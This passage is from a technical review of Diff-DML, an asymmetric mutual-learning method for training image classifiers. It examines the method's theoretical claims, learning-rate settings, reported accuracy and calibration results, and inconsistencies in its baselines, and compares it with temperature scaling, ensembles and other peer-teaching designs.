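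They can therefore replace the term $\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(g \,\|\, f)$ in the primary's loss with $\frac{\alpha}{\beta}\mathrm{KL}(h \,\|\, f)$ without changing any update. They conclude that the method continuously aligns the primary with the ensemble, and that this improves prediction diversity and calibration.

The proposition is correct, but it doesn't support that conclusion. It holds for any fixed $g$. If $g$ gives every class the same probability, the proposition describes label smoothing, and if $g$ comes from a finished teacher, it describes distillation. It also applies to ordinary mutual learning, because the primary's loss is the same there, so it can't explain why one of the two methods is better calibrated.

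The value of $\beta$ is arbitrary too. With $\beta = 0.01$, the "ensemble" is 99% the primary's own prediction, and the updates are exactly the same. So the identity doesn't determine a particular ensemble for the primary to imitate.

The primary also does not end up at the average of the two networks' predictions. Without the label's influence, a primary that gives pneumonia 0.7 while the auxiliary stays at 0.6 would first move toward their average, 0.65. By the time it reaches 0.65, the average has fallen to 0.625, and the average keeps falling as the primary follows it. The primary ends at 0.6, the auxiliary's prediction, where averaging the two networks gains nothing. Even if the primary did reproduce an ensemble's predictions, it would not necessarily be calibrated, because an ensemble of calibrated networks tends to be underconfident.

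### The joint optimum is still the label

Removing the labels from the auxiliary's loss doesn't give the pair a softer optimum. If both networks can choose their probabilities freely for each training image, the best prediction for the auxiliary is $g = f$, and the best for the primary is the mixed target. Substituting the first into the second gives

$$f = \frac{y + \alpha f}{1 + \alpha},$$

so $f = y$ for every value of $\alpha$. Both networks then give the correct class a probability of 1, as in ordinary mutual learning. Both losses are zero at this point, and neither can be lower.

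The asymmetry slows the approach to this optimum. Suppose $\alpha = 1$ and the second network starts by giving pneumonia a probability of 0.6. In each round, the first network moves to its best value given the second network's prediction, and then the second network updates. The next table shows the first network's probability for pneumonia. In the last column, the second network is the auxiliary and moves only a tenth of the way towards the first in each round.

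| Round | Deep mutual learning | Auxiliary copies the primary | Auxiliary moves a tenth of the way |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| 5 | 0.9992 | 0.9875 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 0.999999 | 0.9996 | 0.87 |

In mutual learning, the distance to 1 shrinks to a quarter of its size each round because both networks move towards the label. If the auxiliary only copies the primary, the distance halves each round. With the slow auxiliary, it falls by only 5% per round, and the primary is still at 0.984 after 50 rounds.

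A network like this that is right on 87% of new images would have the correct confidence if training stopped in round 10, but would be overconfident if it stopped in round 50. Any benefit from the asymmetry depends on how long training lasts. Liu and colleagues argue that without cross-entropy the auxiliary stays less overconfident and can correct the primary. The losses don't guarantee this, because if the primary becomes overconfident, the auxiliary's loss is lowest when the auxiliary is equally overconfident.

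Their other reason for withholding the labels is that some labels are ambiguous or wrong. Suppose someone has labelled a scan showing a tumour as healthy. From similar scans, the primary has learned to give tumour 0.7, healthy 0.2 and pneumonia 0.1, and the auxiliary has copied this. With $\alpha = 1$, the primary's target is now 0.6 for healthy and 0.35 for tumour, whereas the label alone would set tumour to 0. This protects the primary to some extent while the auxiliary's prediction stays the same. But the auxiliary trains on the same scan, so if the primary memorises the wrong label, the auxiliary gradually learns it as well.

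### Do the networks stay more diverse?

Liu and colleagues also claim that Diff-DML avoids a loss of prediction diversity that occurs in ordinary mutual learning, and that this is crucial for better calibration. The first half of this claim has some support in the gradients. Take $\alpha = 1$ and let both networks update simultaneously with the same step size. In mutual learning, the difference between their gradients is

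$$(2p_1 - y - p_2) - (2p_2 - y - p_1) = 3(p_1 - p_2).$$

The label cancels out, and what remains only pulls the predictions together. In the asymmetric method, the difference is

$$(2f - y - g) - (g - f) = (f - y) + 2(f - g).$$

Here the label remains because it acts on only one network. It pushes the primary's probability for the correct class above the auxiliary's as long as the primary's is below 1. The gap stops widening when the two terms cancel. If the primary gives the correct class 0.8, they cancel when the auxiliary gives it 0.7. If the primary gives it 0.98, they cancel when the auxiliary gives it 0.97, so the gap nearly vanishes as the primary becomes certain.

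This is a narrow kind of diversity. When the terms cancel, the auxiliary gives each wrong class 1.5 times the primary's probability. If the primary's prediction is (0.8, 0.15, 0.05), the auxiliary's is (0.7, 0.225, 0.075). The auxiliary is less confident but gives the wrong classes the same relative probabilities. In mutual learning, by contrast, Zhang and colleagues attribute the gains to peers that rank the wrong classes differently and pool what they have learned. An auxiliary trained without labels learns about the classes only through the primary. Its different starting weights and architecture can still make it generalise differently, but it has no independent evidence about the right answer.

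It is also unclear why diversity between the two networks should improve the calibration of the primary network, which is the one kept after training. In a deep ensemble, disagreement helps because the networks' predictions are averaged. MTE does not average predictions at inference, so disagreement can affect the primary network only during training, through the target that the auxiliary network provides.

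Diversity among the members of an ensemble can improve calibration when their predictions are averaged. *Improving robustness and calibration in ensembles with diversity regularization* (2022) tested BatchEnsembles, whose members share most of their weights to save computation. ADP, a penalty that encourages diversity, lowered the ECE from 4.6% to 3.2% with two members, from 8.5% to 3.5% with three and from 6.7% to 4.0% with four. Accuracy changed by at most half a percentage point. The ECE was much higher on corrupted images, but the penalty still cut it by roughly 40% to 50%.

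*Diverse Ensembles Improve Calibration* (2020) has more mixed results, despite its title. It compares more and less diverse BatchEnsembles trained with two techniques, stochastic depth (which randomly drops connections within the network) and adversarially altered images.

| Technique | Version | ECE, CIFAR-10 | ECE, CIFAR-100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stochastic depth | Diverse | 1.45% | 8.50% |
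| Stochastic depth | Not diverse | 1.70% | 9.91% |
| Altered images | Diverse | 1.29% | 4.75% |
| Altered images | Not diverse | 1.34% | 4.49% |

The diverse version has the lower ECE in three of the four comparisons, but only the difference for stochastic depth on CIFAR-100 is large. Even there, an ordinary BatchEnsemble did much better, with an ECE of 5.04%. These ensembles all average their members' predictions, so we can't infer much from either set of results about a method that keeps a single network.

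Part of the confusion may come from the word "diversity". In the preprint, Liu and colleagues use it for differences between models when they discuss ensembles, but when they say that an entropy penalty encourages "more diverse" predictions, they mean that one network spreads its probability over more classes. They claim that their feedback loop raises the prediction diversity "of the primary model", which makes more sense in the second meaning. A softer target would spread that model's probability over more classes, directly countering overconfidence. The preprint doesn't measure how much the two networks disagree, so it can't show that disagreement is what improves calibration.

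### Is the auxiliary a lagging target?

A simpler explanation is that the auxiliary lags behind the primary. As the primary fits the labels more closely, the auxiliary still supplies it with the softer probabilities of an earlier stage. The method would then resemble training a network partly on its own past predictions. The last column of the table of rounds shows how such a lag could limit confidence.

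The learning rates, which set the size of each update, seem at first to fit this. Liu and colleagues trained both networks for 350 epochs. The primary's rate was 0.1 for the first 100 epochs and then fell every 50 epochs, while the auxiliary's stayed at 0.01. The other settings were standard, with momentum of 0.9, weight decay of 0.0005 and, on the CIFAR datasets and Tiny-ImageNet, batches of 100 images.

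The preprint gives the learning-rate reduction as "a factor of 10%", which could mean dividing the rate by ten or cutting it by a tenth. Whether the auxiliary network learned more slowly depends on which is meant. The next table shows both readings, assuming the first reduction came after epoch 100.

| Epochs | Primary, divided by ten | Primary, cut by a tenth | Auxiliary |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
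| 1–100 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 101–150 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| 151–200 | 0.001 | 0.081 | 0.01 |
| 201–250 | 0.0001 | 0.073 | 0.01 |
| 251–300 | 0.00001 | 0.066 | 0.01 |
| 301–350 | 0.000001 | 0.059 | 0.01 |

If the rate fell by only a tenth each time, the auxiliary always had the lower rate. But the usual practice is to divide the rate by ten, as Mukhoti and colleagues did in their own 350-epoch runs. In that case, the auxiliary had the lower rate only for the first 100 epochs, and in the last 50 its rate was 10,000 times the primary's. The primary had practically stopped changing by then, so the auxiliary had plenty of time to catch up.

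The delay may have been short even in the first 100 epochs. With 45,000 training images and batches of 100, the auxiliary made 45,000 updates in that time. A network that learns at a tenth of the speed of another can still follow it closely if the other changes slowly enough.

The constant rate could also keep the target soft through noise. A network that keeps training at 0.01 makes fairly large, noisy changes to its weights, so it usually fits the training images less exactly than one whose rate falls towards zero. In Mukhoti and colleagues' runs, calibration got worse after the learning rate was first reduced. An auxiliary whose rate is never reduced might never reach that stage, and might go on giving softer probabilities while the primary's rate falls, in which case noise would matter more than delay.

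Both explanations are speculative, because no experiment in the preprint varies the auxiliary's learning rate. A very small auxiliary network, which presumably could not follow the primary well, gave much worse calibration than a ResNet did, so a softer target isn't always better.

Liu and colleagues compared MTE with deep mutual learning on CIFAR-100, tuning $\alpha$ for both, and found similar accuracy but better calibration for MTE. However, they describe a constant learning rate only for MTE's auxiliary network. If both networks in mutual learning used the primary network's schedule, the two methods differed in both the second network's loss and its learning rate, and either could explain MTE's better calibration.

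Four training runs could separate the effect of withholding labels from the effect of the constant learning rate. The auxiliary network would train with and without labels, at both the constant and the falling rate. If the benefit comes from withholding labels, the runs without them should give better calibration at both rates. If it comes from the constant rate, ordinary mutual learning should improve when one of its networks trains at 0.01 throughout. Recording the auxiliary network's average confidence on the training images in each run would show whether it provides a softer target late in training.

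## What the experiments report about accuracy and calibration together

Liu and colleagues tested their method with two primary networks, a ResNet-34 and a ResNet-50, on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes. The auxiliary network was a smaller ResNet-18.

The next table combines the scores from Liu and colleagues' 2025 supplement with the preprint's scores for CIFAR-100. It labels both versions of the method Diff-DML. Each cell gives the ResNet-34 score first and the ResNet-50 score second, in percent.

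| Method | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 ECE | CIFAR-100 accuracy | CIFAR-100 ECE | Tiny-ImageNet accuracy | Tiny-ImageNet ECE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cross-entropy | 94.53 / 94.70 | 2.26 / 2.68 | 76.93 / 77.54 | 8.81 / 10.39 | 54.73 / 54.38 | 7.63 / 6.14 |
| Cross-entropy, temperature-scaled | 94.53 / 94.70 | 0.51 / 0.34 | – | – | 54.73 / 54.38 | 1.92 / 1.62 |
| Focal loss with MDCA | 94.75 / 94.16 | 0.87 / 0.68 | 76.76 / 75.61 | 1.30 / 1.02 | 53.92 / 52.98 | 3.00 / 3.14 |
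| Mutual learning | 94.84 / 94.10 | 1.26 / 1.06 | – | – | 56.44 / 56.50 | 3.78 / 2.52 |
| Diff-DML | 95.39 / 95.20 | 0.68 / 0.90 | 78.20 / 79.05 | 0.65 / 0.86 | 57.50 / 58.02 | 1.33 / 1.20 |
| Three-network ensemble | 95.79 / 95.63 | 1.19 / 0.77 | 79.34 / 79.63 | 2.95 / 4.40 | 58.78 / 57.60 | 1.95 / 3.32 |

Networks trained with mutual learning had roughly half the ECE of those trained with cross-entropy in all four comparisons. The mutual learning losses set no lasting limit on confidence, so this reduction must come from how training proceeds. Accuracy rose by 1.7 and 2.1 points on Tiny-ImageNet, but on CIFAR-10 it rose by 0.3 points for the ResNet-34 and fell by 0.6 points for the ResNet-50.

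Diff-DML had higher accuracy and lower ECE than mutual learning in all four comparisons. With the ResNet-34 on Tiny-ImageNet, its accuracy was 57.50%, compared with 56.44% for mutual learning, and its ECE was 1.33%, compared with 3.78%. The difference in ECE was smallest for the ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, at 0.16 points. Diff-DML was also more accurate than cross-entropy in all six combinations of network and dataset, by 0.5 to 3.6 points. Focal loss with MDCA, the competing method that Liu and colleagues single out, had a low ECE on the CIFAR datasets but was 1.4 and 3.4 points less accurate than Diff-DML on CIFAR-100.

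The ensemble was more accurate than Diff-DML in five of the six combinations, by 0.4 to 1.3 points, but its ECE was higher in five. The ensemble averages its members' probabilities without fitting a temperature. In two CIFAR-100 tests described earlier, by Rahaman and Thiery and by Wu and Gales, fitting one temperature to the average cut the ECE by about two fifths. A similar cut here would lower the ECE of the CIFAR-100 ensembles to about 1.8% and 2.6%, still higher than Diff-DML's.

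With a second ResNet-18 auxiliary, Diff-DML came closer to the ensemble's accuracy on the harder datasets, reaching 79.14% and 79.30% on CIFAR-100, and 58.60% and 58.08% on Tiny-ImageNet. The second auxiliary made almost no difference on CIFAR-10.

### Against temperature scaling

On CIFAR-10, temperature scaling alone gave ECEs of 0.51% and 0.34%, lower than Diff-DML's 0.68% and 0.90%. On Tiny-ImageNet, Diff-DML had the lower ECE. All these values are so small that much of each is due to chance. The next table compares them with the noise floor, the ECE that a perfectly calibrated network would have on 10,000 test images. The floors for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are the earlier estimates for networks with 95% and 78% accuracy. For Tiny-ImageNet, the same formula gives about 1.2% if the confidences are spread evenly over the 15 bins. The figure after ± is the standard deviation between test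 sets.

| Dataset | Floor | Temperature scaling | Diff-DML |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.45% ± 0.12 | 0.51%, 0.34% | 0.68%, 0.90% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.92% ± 0.21 | – | 0.65%, 0.86% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 1.2% ± 0.25 | 1.92%, 1.62% | 1.33%, 1.20% |

By this measure, the temperature-scaled networks on CIFAR-10 and the Diff-DML networks on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet are indistinguishable from perfectly calibrated ones. The ECEs of Diff-DML on CIFAR-10 (0.90%) and temperature scaling on Tiny-ImageNet (1.92%) are about three standard deviations or more above the floor. Both probably include some real miscalibration, but well under one percentage point. The ECE therefore gives little reason to prefer one method to the other.

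Liu and colleagues report slightly lower classwise-ECE on CIFAR-10 for Diff-DML (0.24% and 0.26%) than for temperature scaling (0.30% and 0.32%). Chance alone would give roughly 0.26% if a 95%-accurate network puts most of its remaining probability on one other class. Temperature scaling may slightly exceed this because one temperature can't correct errors that differ between classes. On Tiny-ImageNet, the two methods are almost equal, at about 0.15% each.

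Vector scaling, which fits a factor and an offset for each class, did about as well as Diff-DML on Tiny-ImageNet, with ECEs of 1.46% and 1.52%. Dirichlet calibration failed there, giving ECEs of 7.19% and 10.08% and lowering accuracy by 2.2 and 4.6 points. With 200 classes it has 40,200 parameters, and the held-out set has only 5,000 images, so it probably overfitted, as matrix scaling did in Guo and colleagues' tests.

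Diff-DML's clearer advantage is in accuracy, which temperature scaling leaves unchanged. On CIFAR-10, the size of this advantage depends on which ordinary network it is compared with. The supplement lists two, "CE" and "Baseline", without explaining how they differ. Liu and colleagues applied temperature scaling to "CE", but "Baseline" was more accurate, at 95.03% and 94.91%. Scaling "Baseline" instead would have reduced Diff-DML's lead from 0.9 and 0.5 percentage points to 0.4 and 0.3. An accuracy near 95% has a standard error of about 0.2 points on 10,000 images, so a lead that small could be due to chance. On Tiny-ImageNet, Diff-DML leads both ordinary networks by about 3 points.

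The supplement's tables don't include mutual learning with temperature scaling, the most relevant comparison for Diff-DML. On Tiny-ImageNet, temperature scaling cut the ECE of a ResNet-34 trained with cross-entropy from 7.63% to 1.92%, so it could probably remove much of mutual learning's 3.78% too. In that case, most of Diff-DML's calibration advantage over mutual learning would disappear, but its accuracy lead of 0.6 to 1.5 points would remain. *Ensemble Distillation for Structured Prediction* (2020) offers some support from a different task, finding names in German text, where temperature scaling further improved the calibration of students that had already learned from an ensemble.

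### Detecting errors and unfamiliar images

A network's confidences are also useful if they are lower for its errors than for its correct predictions. Temperature scaling hardly changes the order of the confidences, so it couldn't match any improvement Diff-DML made in separating errors from correct predictions.

Liu and colleagues measured this with the AUROC and a threshold test. For the test, they set the confidence threshold so that 95% of correct predictions passed, then measured the share of errors that also passed.

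| Method | CIFAR-10 AUROC | CIFAR-10 errors that pass | CIFAR-100 AUROC | CIFAR-100 errors that pass |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cross-entropy | 91.80% | 38.53% | 86.93% | 45.95% |
| MMCE | 93.59% | 23.00% | 87.00% | 45.97% |
| Focal loss with MDCA | 92.41% | 32.80% | 86.56% | 45.08% |
| Three-network ensemble | 94.08% | 22.37% | 88.19% | 40.04% |
| Diff-DML | 94.87% | 16.63% | 88.38% | 39.62% |

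A network with 95% accuracy makes 500 errors on 10,000 images. At these rates, 193 of those errors would pass the threshold with cross-entropy and 83 with Diff-DML. The sampling error of each rate is about 2 points, so chance in the selection of test images does not explain the difference, although the difference could still vary between training runs. On CIFAR-100, the improvement over cross-entropy is smaller, and Diff-DML and the ensemble are practically equal.

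These results are the best evidence that Diff-DML improves refinement as well as calibration. The table also shows how far refinement and calibration can diverge. On CIFAR-10, MMCE had an ECE above 3%, several times that of focal loss with MDCA, but its confidences separated errors from correct predictions much better.

Another test mixed the usual test images with images from a different dataset, which should receive low confidence. For networks trained on CIFAR-10, these unfamiliar images came from CIFAR-100, a similar dataset, or from SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers. In this test, the threshold was set to let 95% of the familiar images pass.

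| Training data and unfamiliar pictures | Cross-entropy | Ensemble | Diff-DML |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, with CIFAR-100 | 69.48% | 33.89% | 30.12% |
| CIFAR-10, with SVHN | 19.80% | 13.31% | 10.51% |
| CIFAR-100, with CIFAR-10 | 68.26% | 56.21% | 56.21% |
| CIFAR-100, with SVHN | 45.87% | 48.70% | 37.84% |

The figures are the shares of unfamiliar pictures that pass as familiar. Diff-DML matched or beat the ensemble each time, but it still fails often. More than half of the CIFAR-10 pictures passed as familiar in a network trained on CIFAR-100. A low ECE on the usual test set does not rule out such failures, because it covers only images that belong to one of the network's classes.

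### Corrupted images and new domains

Liu and colleagues also tested the networks on corrupted CIFAR test images, with 16 kinds of corruption at five levels of severity. They report that Diff-DML with one auxiliary was about as well calibrated as the best existing methods, and with two auxiliaries it had a lower ECE than the others. They summarise these results in a chart of ECEs on CIFAR-100, so the difference is hard to state exactly.

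A harder test used PACS, a collection of photographs, art, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object. Researchers usually train on three of these types of image and test on the fourth, but the preprint doesn't describe its own procedure.

| Domain | Cross-entropy accuracy | Cross-entropy ECE | Diff-DML accuracy | Diff-DML ECE | Lowest ECE of a rival method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
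| Art | 50.10% | 30.80% | 55.52% | 13.70% | 12.62% (focal loss) |
| Sketch | 52.45% | 23.08% | 64.55% | 3.62% | 3.06% (focal loss) |
| Cartoon | 62.96% | 22.80% | 65.53% | 12.97% | 6.91% (ensemble) |
| Photo | 65.63% | 19.85% | 74.25% | 6.00% | 4.70% (MMCE) |

Diff-DML improved on cross-entropy in both accuracy and ECE in every domain, and Liu and colleagues note that no other method did. Its ECE averaged over the four domains was 9.1%, compared with 10.1% for focal loss and 10.8% for the ensemble, so their statement that it outperformed the other methods in calibration is true of the average. In each single domain, however, another method had a lower ECE than Diff-DML with one auxiliary. With two auxiliaries, Diff-DML had the lowest ECE on sketches, at 2.63%.

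An ECE near 13% on art and cartoons is far larger than sampling noise alone would produce. If the network was overconfident throughout, its average confidence on art was about 69%, but it was right only 56% of the time. The same method had an ECE below 1.4% in every test on familiar data, so a low ECE on familiar data doesn't predict good calibration on a new kind of picture. A temperature fitted on the original domains could also fail to calibrate the network on new ones, but the PACS results don't include temperature scaling.

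### The choice of auxiliary

The method depends on a reasonably capable auxiliary. Liu and colleagues trained a ResNet-34 with four different auxiliaries, the weakest of which was a convolutional network with two hidden layers.

| Auxiliary | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 ECE | CIFAR-100 accuracy | CIFAR-100 ECE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two-layer convolutional network | 94.35% | 8.00% | 76.09% | 5.31% |
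| ResNet-18 | 95.39% | 0.68% | 78.20% | 0.65% |
| ResNet-34 | 95.48% | 0.65% | 79.46% | 1.17% |
| ResNet-50 | 95.48% | 0.57% | 79.02% | 0.78% |

With the weak auxiliary, the ECE on CIFAR-10 was 8 points, several times that of ordinary cross-entropy training. The network was right 94.35% of the time and confidence can't exceed 100%, so overconfidence can account for at most 5.65 of those points. At least 2.35 points must be underconfidence, and the true share is probably much larger.

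This fits the explanation that the auxiliary network supplies soft targets. A small network can't match the primary's confident predictions on all the training images, so its targets stay too soft, and the primary learns to be less confident than it should be. A temperature below 1 would probably correct much of the calibration error, but not the loss of about one point in accuracy.

Making the auxiliary network larger than a ResNet-18 helped little. On CIFAR-10, accuracy rose by 0.1 points. On CIFAR-100, it rose by 1.3 points with a ResNet-34 auxiliary and 0.8 with a ResNet-50, but when the primary network was a ResNet-50, neither larger auxiliary raised accuracy.

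### Variation between training runs

The tables in the preprint and the supplement give a single number for each result, with no error bars and no mention of repeated runs, so we can't tell directly whether a one-point lead would appear again in a second run.

On Tiny-ImageNet, Liu and colleagues added another peer to ordinary mutual learning. The ResNet-34's accuracy rose from 56.44% to 57.46%, while the ResNet-50's fell from 56.50% to 55.72%. It is not obvious why an extra peer would help one network and harm the other, so chance may explain much of both changes, which are about as large as Diff-DML's lead over mutual learning. With the extra peer, the ResNet-34 nearly matched Diff-DML's accuracy of 57.50%, but its ECE was still higher, at 3.24%.

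*BD-KD* (Amara, Sepahvand and colleagues, 2022) gives accuracies over three runs, including some from earlier work. For a ResNet-34 trained together with a smaller network on Tiny-ImageNet, the standard deviation was 0.43 points. If Liu and colleagues' runs vary as much, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 0.6 points. Diff-DML's 1.06-point lead over mutual learning with the ResNet-34 is then suggestive but not conclusive. However, Diff-DML beat mutual learning in all four comparisons, which is harder to attribute to chance, and its lead over cross-entropy on Tiny-ImageNet is several times larger than this variation.

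In those earlier results, a ResNet-34 trained without a peer had an accuracy of 63.18% on Tiny-ImageNet, more than 8 points above Liu and colleagues' cross-entropy networks and almost 6 above Diff-DML, so Liu and colleagues' baseline may be weak. The training setups differ, for instance in learning rate and number of epochs. If overfitting explains the lower accuracy of Liu and colleagues' networks, any method that limits overfitting would help more in their setup than in a better one. Their CIFAR-100 baseline is less of a concern, since its 77.54% for a ResNet-50 is close to the 77.81% that Luo and colleagues reported.

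### Baselines that changed between versions

The preprint and the 2025 supplement report the same accuracy and ECE for the new method on all three datasets, but they differ on several scores for rival methods. The next table shows the main differences. It includes DTDP, which removes low-confidence training examples every few epochs.

| Rival method, dataset and network | Accuracy, preprint | Accuracy, supplement | ECE, preprint | ECE, supplement |
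| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Focal loss, Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-34 | 53.28% | 54.16% | 1.19% | 2.72% |
| Focal loss with MDCA, Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-34 | 53.44% | 53.92% | 1.33% | 3.00% |
| Focal loss with MDCA, Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 52.84% | 52.98% | 2.16% | 3.14% |
| Focal loss with DTDP, CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 93.47% | 93.88% | 0.59% | 2.35% |
| MMCE, CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 93.34% | 94.34% | 3.25% | 3.29% |

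The CIFAR-100 comparison also seems to have changed. In the preprint, Liu and colleagues report that with one auxiliary and a ResNet-50, their method had a 15.7% lower ECE than focal loss with MDCA. In the published abstract, they report a 43.8% reduction. They still list their method's ECE as 0.86% in the supplement, so the ECE for focal loss with MDCA must have risen from 1.02% to about 1.53%.

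The supplement doesn't explain the changes. One possible reason is that the settings for the competing methods were chosen by a different rule. Liu and colleagues tried three strengths of focal loss. Choosing the one with the highest validation accuracy instead of the best calibration would tend to raise both accuracy and ECE, and both rose in most of the rows. This can't explain every change, because the accuracy of the ResNet-50 trained with focal loss and MDCA on CIFAR-10 rose from 93.69% to 94.16% while its ECE stayed at 0.68%. New training runs or corrected errors could also be responsible.

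The changes alter some rankings. In the preprint, focal loss had a lower ECE than Diff-DML with the ResNet-34 on Tiny-ImageNet, and focal loss with DTDP had a lower ECE than Diff-DML with the ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10. In the supplement, Diff-DML has the lower ECE in both cases. It is also more accurate than these methods in both versions, though sometimes only slightly. On Tiny-ImageNet, a single ResNet-50 trained with focal loss and DTDP reached 57.92% accuracy, compared with 58.02% for Diff-DML.

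### Evidence from other groups

No independent group appears to have repeated the Diff-DML experiments. *Corroborative Learning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites Diff-DML as a method that preserves differences between networks' predictions, but this citation describes the method's aim and is not a new test of its calibration.

Independent results give some support to ordinary mutual learning's effect on accuracy. In earlier CIFAR-100 results that Amara and colleagues list, a small MobileNet reached 66.23% accuracy when it trained together with a wide ResNet, compared with 60.07% when it was distilled from a fixed teacher. These figures don't cover calibration, so they can't confirm the lower ECE that Liu and colleagues measured.

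*Model and Feature Diversity for Bayesian Neural Networks in Mutual Learning* (2024) is relevant to the claim that peers should stay different. Bayesian neural networks have a probability distribution over each weight instead of a single value. Training these networks to differ from their peers while they learned from each other improved accuracy over ordinary mutual learning by up to 0.95 points on CIFAR-100, and also improved NLL and ECE. The improvement in NLL is useful evidence because NLL includes refinement and is missing from Liu and colleagues' tables. But a Bayesian network usually averages predictions over several samples of its weights, so diversity may help it in ways that don't apply to the single network that Diff-DML keeps.

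Other recent methods improve accuracy and calibration together without an auxiliary network like Diff-DML's. *Deep Probabilistic Supervision for Image Classification* (2025) reports accuracy about 3 points higher than ordinary training for a ResNet and a DenseNet, and ECE more than 60% lower for convolutional networks on CIFAR-100. *Calibration in One Go* (2026) trains a network and a calibrator, which corrects the network's probabilities, in the same run. It needs no separate calibration data, adds only one setting (the calibrator's learning rate), and is competitive with more complex methods in both accuracy and calibration. Neither paper compares its method directly with Diff-DML, but both give reason to doubt that an auxiliary network is necessary.

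### The cost of training and use

Diff-DML takes more computation to train than a single network, but no more to use. A ResNet-18 needs roughly half as much computation per image as a ResNet-34 or ResNet-50. The next table uses this ratio to give approximate amounts of computation, as multiples of the amount for one ordinary primary network.

| Method | Training | Use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cross-entropy, with or without temperature scaling | 1 | 1 |
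| Diff-DML, one ResNet-18 auxiliary | 1.5 | 1 |
| Diff-DML, two ResNet-18 auxiliaries | 2 | 1 |
| Three-network ensemble | 3 | 3 |

Each value of $\alpha$ requires a new training run, so trying five values with one auxiliary would take about 7.5 times the computation of one ordinary run. Focal loss and MMCE also have settings that need separate runs, whereas fitting a temperature takes one pass over the held-out images and a search for a single number.

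Both networks also have to fit in memory during training. Liu and colleagues ran everything on a single graphics card, and for PACS they had to reduce the batch size from 100 images to 20. For a hospital that trains one small network and then uses it on millions of scans, the extra training demands might be worth a point or two of accuracy. If the hospital needs only better calibration on scans like those in its training data, temperature scaling achieves about the same with almost no extra computation.

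## Other forms of peer teaching, and what each passes between networks

Diff-DML changes which of the two networks learns from the labels. Other designs change which network teaches, or let networks share their internal features as well as their predictions. The next table compares several of these designs, and two in which information flows only one way, with ordinary mutual learning.

| Design | Who teaches whom | What passes between them | Calibration results |
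| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deep mutual learning | Each network teaches the other | Predictions | None at first, ECE in later work |
| Bayesian mutual learning | Each network teaches the other | Predictions, with penalties on similar weights and features | ECE and NLL |
| Competitive distillation | The best network on each batch teaches the rest | Predictions and features | None |
| Asymmetric Decision-Making | A large and a small network teach each other | Predictions both ways, features only from large to small | Curves for one pair, no ECE |
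| Distillation from a softened teacher | A finished network teaches a student | Predictions | ECE for two pairs |
| Companion Confidence Calibration | A language model supplies a confidence predictor | Internal states, and whether each answer was right | ECE and AUROC |

### Bayesian peers

In *Model and Feature Diversity for Bayesian Neural Networks in Mutual Learning*, Pham and colleagues trained Bayesian networks in pairs. Every weight in these networks has a mean and a standard deviation. After training, they drew 50 sets of weights from each network and averaged the predictions, so each network works like an ensemble.

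The two networks match each other's predictions through a KL term, as in ordinary mutual learning, and two further terms keep them different. One uses the distance between their weight distributions,

$$D = \|\mu_1 - \mu_2\|^2 + \|\sigma_1 - \sigma_2\|^2,$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the lists of means and standard deviations. It adds $\ln(1 + e^{-D})$ to the loss, which falls as the networks move apart but soon levels off. Subtracting $D$ itself would let the distance grow quickly and disrupt training.

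As published, this term should do almost nothing, because it levels off as the distance $D$ grows. Its slope is about $e^{-D}$, which is only two billionths at $D = 20$. $D$ is the sum of squared differences over all the weights, so for two unrelated ResNet-20s with standard starting weights it would be in the hundreds before training begins. Pham and colleagues may have scaled the distance in their code.

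The other term combines features from different depths of each network, uses them to calculate how similar the images in a batch are to one another, and penalises the two networks if their patterns of similarity match. Pushing the raw features apart did not help. Pham and colleagues suggest that the networks then became too different to learn from each other.

One network in each pair started from the weights of a trained ordinary network and the other started from scratch, so the second learned through something close to ordinary distillation. The next table gives the first network's results, averaged over three runs.

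| Training | CIFAR-100 accuracy | NLL | ECE | ImageNet accuracy | NLL | ECE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary network | 72.88% | 1.146 | 15.3% | 69.76% | 1.247 | 13.0% |
| Bayesian, alone | 71.94% | 1.764 | 18.9% | 66.95% | 1.389 | 13.2% |
| Bayesian, mutual learning | 73.79% | 0.997 | 8.5% | 67.65% | 1.335 | 13.0% |
| Bayesian, with diversity terms | 74.20% | 0.954 | 6.9% | 68.16% | 1.311 | 12.9% |

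The CIFAR-100 networks are ResNet-56s and the ImageNet networks are ResNet-18s. On CIFAR-100, most of the improvement in calibration came from matching predictions, and the diversity terms contributed less. Pham and colleagues tested the two diversity terms separately only for accuracy, so we can't tell which one lowered the ECE. For a pair of ResNet-20s, average accuracy was 68.44% with neither term, 69.00% with the weight term, 68.81% with the feature term and 69.39% with both.

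On ImageNet the method hardly changed the ECE, and the ordinary network had better accuracy and NLL than any of the Bayesian ones. Oddly, four networks with very different NLLs all have an ECE of about 13%, and the paper doesn't explain why. It also doesn't apply temperature scaling, which might remove much of the calibration error on either dataset.

In another test, Pham and colleagues kept the 80% of CIFAR-100 images on which a network's sampled predictions disagreed least. A ResNet-32 was right on 80.60% of these images with the diversity terms and 80.10% without them. But with the terms it was also 0.69 points more accurate on the full test set, so the result doesn't show that they made disagreement among its predictions a better guide to its errors.

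### Learning only from the current best network

Shi, Diao and colleagues (2025), in *Competitive Distillation*, argue that it makes little sense for the best network in a group to learn from weaker ones. In their method, the network with the lowest cross-entropy on a batch becomes the teacher for that batch and learns only from the labels. The others learn from the labels, the teacher's predictions and its internal features. At every step, one randomly chosen network also receives strongly altered images, for example with added noise or a tight crop. If this raises its loss, it is unlikely to become the teacher, so the others are less likely to learn from its worsened predictions.

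The teacher changes often during training. Even when a ResNet-56 trained with the much larger ResNet-152, each sometimes had the lower loss.

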